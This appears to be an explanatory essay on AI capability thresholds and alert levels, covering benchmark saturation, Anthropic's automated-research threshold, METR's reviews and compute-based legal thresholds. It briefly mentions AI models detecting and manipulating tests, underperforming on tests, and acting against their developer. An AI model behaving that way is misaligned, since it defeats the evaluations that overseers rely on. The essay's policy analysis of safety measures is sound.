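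The Code also asks for a safety margin that allows for model improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose last few forecasts gave dates that were four months too late should therefore start preparing at least four months earlier than its next forecast suggests.

### Why a full score settles nothing

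Many safety tests aim to rule out a danger. The tester picks a task that any dangerous model could do, such as answering questions about laboratory methods. If a model fails the task despite good elicitation, it probably can't cause the harm in question either. If it passes, the danger is possible but not confirmed, because causing the harm may require many other skills.

This kind of test stops working when scores saturate. In the hypothetical below, the tester initially assigns a 20% probability to a model being dangerous, and dangerous models pass the test 98% of the time.

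| | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the test is hard | 30% | 0.7% | 45% |
| Once the test is saturated | 95% | 9% | 21% |

While the test is hard, a model that fails it is very unlikely to be dangerous. Once nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, and the tester no longer has the evidence of safety that a fail used to provide.

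Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show that a model can pass a relevant test without posing the danger in question. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A perfect score on questions about known laboratory methods removes a reason to think a model is below CB-1, but is only weak evidence that it has reached CB-2.

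OpenAI distinguished the two kinds of finding in its statements about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which described a gap in the evidence for safety. On 1 September, it made a judgment about the model itself, naming Astra its first at that level. The statements came 25 days apart, and building new security usually takes far longer. A developer that treats "cannot rule out" as a reason to wait for more evidence can easily use up its lead time.

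Anthropic ran into the same problem with automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic kept this risk at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In May, METR had concluded that the previous report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". Without a test that models fail, Anthropic has to rely on capability trends and its staff's impressions, which are much harder to interpret.

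Low scores can mislead too. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, so a tester with the weaker harness could have ruled out an ability the model had. Anthropic also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Reading transcripts only partly helps. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an AI judge that compared transcripts did no better than a baseline in four of ten half-year tests in maths and science. In cybersecurity, its error rose about fourfold when the researchers hid the models' tool use. Outside reviewers who want to rule out hacking ability therefore need the full record of what the model did. Even then, the judge may underestimate a new type of model, as it did with the first reasoning models.

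### Working out an alert level

An alert level has to be low enough that capability can't reach the danger level before the safeguards are ready. If capability grows exponentially, the calculation is short:

alert level = danger level / 2^((lead time + time between tests) / doubling time)

The time between tests matters because a model can exceed the alert level the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one.

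Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours. Safeguards take 6 months to build and tests run every 2 months, so the developer needs 8 months' warning. With a doubling time of 4 months, the horizon doubles twice in that time, so the alert level is 40 / 4 = 10 hours. If measured horizons may be only half the true value, the developer has to halve the alert level to 5 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 8 months | Alert level | Alert level if readings may be half the true value |
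|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 8.6 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 4 months at first, then 2 months from the fifth month on | 3 | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

METR's original long-run estimate of the doubling time is 7 months, and the latest reported estimate is 3.6 months. In the last row, progress speeds up during the preparation. Allowing for this lowers the alert level as much as allowing for a twofold measurement error.

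METR's published time horizons allow a rough check of these alerts. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would have triggered the 10-hour alert in February, seven months earlier, which is just enough time for safeguards that take six months. GPT-5.2 would have triggered the 5-hour alert in December 2025, nine months before GPT-6 Astra's result.

The 18-hour alert, which assumes slower growth, would have failed. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's tasks couldn't measure anything longer, so nobody could have told whether it had passed 18. Even if the alert had gone off that day, it would have given only five months' warning. Another advantage of a low alert level is that tests can still measure horizons that short. This check is an easier test of the method than a real case would be, because METR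 changed its tasks before the Astra result and nobody has shown that 40 hours marks any particular danger.

Lowering an alert level can make developers prepare safeguards too early. At a 4-month doubling time, moving the alert from 10 hours to 5 starts preparation four months sooner, and if the measurements were right, the safeguards will be ready four months before anyone needs them. Developers can limit this drawback by acting in stages, with less demanding steps such as writing harder tests at the lower level and more demanding ones such as restricting access at the higher. Anthropic suggests in its policy that, for automated research, it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

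The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work once they are in place. The security blogger reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The lead time should therefore include time to check the safeguards.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its hardest to measure, because one of the two ways to meet it concerns speed. The other is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is close to this.

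The other case is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capability.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- The doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff or more compute.
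- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. By the same arithmetic, the gain is 65-fold at 1.9 times the normal rate and 17-fold at 1.3 times.

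The choice of baseline can decide the result. If the earlier pace is 15 points a year on Anthropic's index, the threshold is 30, and METR's recent slope of about 29 is just below it. But Anthropic has to use the fastest pace it sustained without significant help from AI. If that were 20 points a year, the threshold would be 40, and the same slope would be well below it.

The conditions on speed and cause can both be met without AI doubling the pace on its own. They are met if Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Whether the trend will bring further acceleration has to be forecast separately, because a company could double its pace once and then stay at that speed.

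In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version, quoted by Brinsa, was less certain: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

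METR had a point. With a baseline of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that rate is less than half a point a year, while the uncertainty range for a single model on Epoch AI's index can be six points wide. Measurements this uncertain can't show whether the true value is above or below 2, so writing "less than two" made an inconclusive result look like a pass.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based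 on her reading of her colleagues' report on October and of Anthropic's policy. Part of the disagreement is about dates, because a company that is speeding up can be below the threshold in July and above it in October. Outsiders can't resolve all of it, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own position changed within two weeks. Zinner traces it through successive versions of the prospectus for its stock-market listing:

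| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | It didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, but was uncertain (from that model's system card) |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models |

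The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole trajectory. The ruling depends on the word "expect" in the policy. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a threshold that counted only observed doubling would be reached after the doubling had already happened. Counting expected doubling makes the threshold work more like an alert level. That was a reasonable way to use it, given how close the central estimates were to the threshold.

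Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the predicted speed-up. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The wording that allows early action would also let a company declare a threshold met, or not met, on evidence nobody else can see.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, keep full logs of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically check its models' conduct. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering models past the threshold. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

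After its listing, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution to improve the protection of model weights and the company's alignment standards, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Tying the start to the state of the safeguards is better than fixing a date, though Anthropic alone decides whether they are good enough. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders had told investors that developing AI safely might require slower progress, especially when AI itself is speeding up that progress.

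### "Scores have flattened, so safeguards can wait"

This argument sounds cautious about the evidence, but it needs five separate claims to be true:

1. The best score on a test has stopped rising.
2. The ability that the test measures has stopped rising too.
3. So has the dangerous ability.
4. It will stay where it is for as long as the safeguards take to build.
5. It is still below the danger level.

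Scores may look flat because charts of public models omit unreleased systems, such as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Those unreleased systems are the ones that matter for risks such as theft or a model acting against its developer.

A benchmark score can flatten while ability keeps rising. The test may have run out of hard items, as SWE-bench Verified did, it may reject correct answers, or the harness may be limiting the model. Arguments that a model is below a safety threshold most often fail because they overlook this. The error is dangerous because it leads people to underestimate ability, and tests tend to saturate when models are becoming very capable.

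Even a real plateau in one skill may not extend to a dangerous one. Epoch AI's general index barely covered cybersecurity, so a plateau in the index would have been poor evidence about models' hacking ability.

A plateau can also end before a developer has time to build safeguards. Within weeks of the November 2024 reports of a scaling wall, OpenAI released o1, which scored 16 ECI points above GPT-4. A developer that needed six months to build safeguards and had slowed its work on them during the plateau would have finished too late.

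A plateau doesn't show whether capability has levelled off above or below the danger threshold. This is easy to overlook because a flat curve seems to be only about the speed of progress. A model that can already help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if next year's model will be no better at it.

It can still be reasonable for a developer to wait, but only if its best internal model, given good tools and a generous budget, scores well below the alert level on a test of the dangerous skill itself. The test would also need enough harder items to show an improvement. Those results would justify waiting only until the next test.

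### "One measure is accelerating, so act on it alone"

A steep curve can mislead in the opposite direction. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates of how much its progress had sped up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, reports that these estimates depended on which model marked the start of the faster period. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.5 made growth rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, while starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, made growth rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

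The higher figure depended almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart. If each score had a random error of about 3 points, those errors alone would make the slope uncertain by about 25 points a year. Using six more months of models, METR later estimated a slope of about 29 points a year. Someone relying on the April figure would have expected the frontier to reach a danger level 30 points higher in about five months, instead of about a year at METR's rate.

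A real change in a capability index's slope may not reflect a change in the danger that a threshold covers. Part of Mythos's gain, for example, may have been a one-off jump. An index of coding and maths can also accelerate while the skills needed to make a pathogen improve at their old pace. Adding expensive biological safeguards because of that acceleration would be a response to the wrong measure.

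How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of ten, only about 23% of alarms would be correct at the false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations. A response is then worthwhile only if, when the alarm is real, it prevents at least 4.4 times as much harm as it causes. An extra round of tests easily meets that standard. A six-month halt in training might not, since it idles staff and chips, delays useful products and may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Repeated false alarms also make people less willing to act on later alarms.

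If a second, independent method with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the probability that the acceleration is real rises from 23% to about 43%. Alarms from two indexes built from the same benchmarks would raise it much less, because the same faulty or newly added tests could set off both.

A single accelerating measure is a good reason to test sooner and to start any preparation that is easy or slow to complete. More demanding steps should wait for support from a different kind of evidence, such as success rates in real work. However, if a model performs the dangerous task itself in a realistic test, that one result is enough to act on because it shows the capability directly.

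### Thresholds counted in training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training compute rather than capability tests. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the federal government on models above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

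Compute has advantages as a trigger. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so a compute threshold gives warning before there is a model to test. Unlike a benchmark score, compute can't saturate, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

A fixed training-compute threshold lets through steadily more capable models, because capability also rises through other inputs. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, with an uncertainty interval of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

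Using reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep a model below a legal compute threshold. California's law counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model. In the EU's law, a recital that guides interpretation also counts compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

Neither law's figure accounts for what happens after training. A model that reasons for longer on each question, or runs in a better harness, can do more with the same training compute. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from one trained model in two setups, and a regulator that looked only at training compute would have no reason to treat those setups differently.

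Lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve would keep it at roughly the same capability, but it would soon cover many small developers whose models were years behind the frontier. The EU has a better remedy, which is to allow exceptions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes.

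Compute thresholds are useful for deciding which developers have to test their models and report the results. Being below the threshold doesn't prove that a model is safe, and it becomes weaker evidence of safety as algorithms improve.
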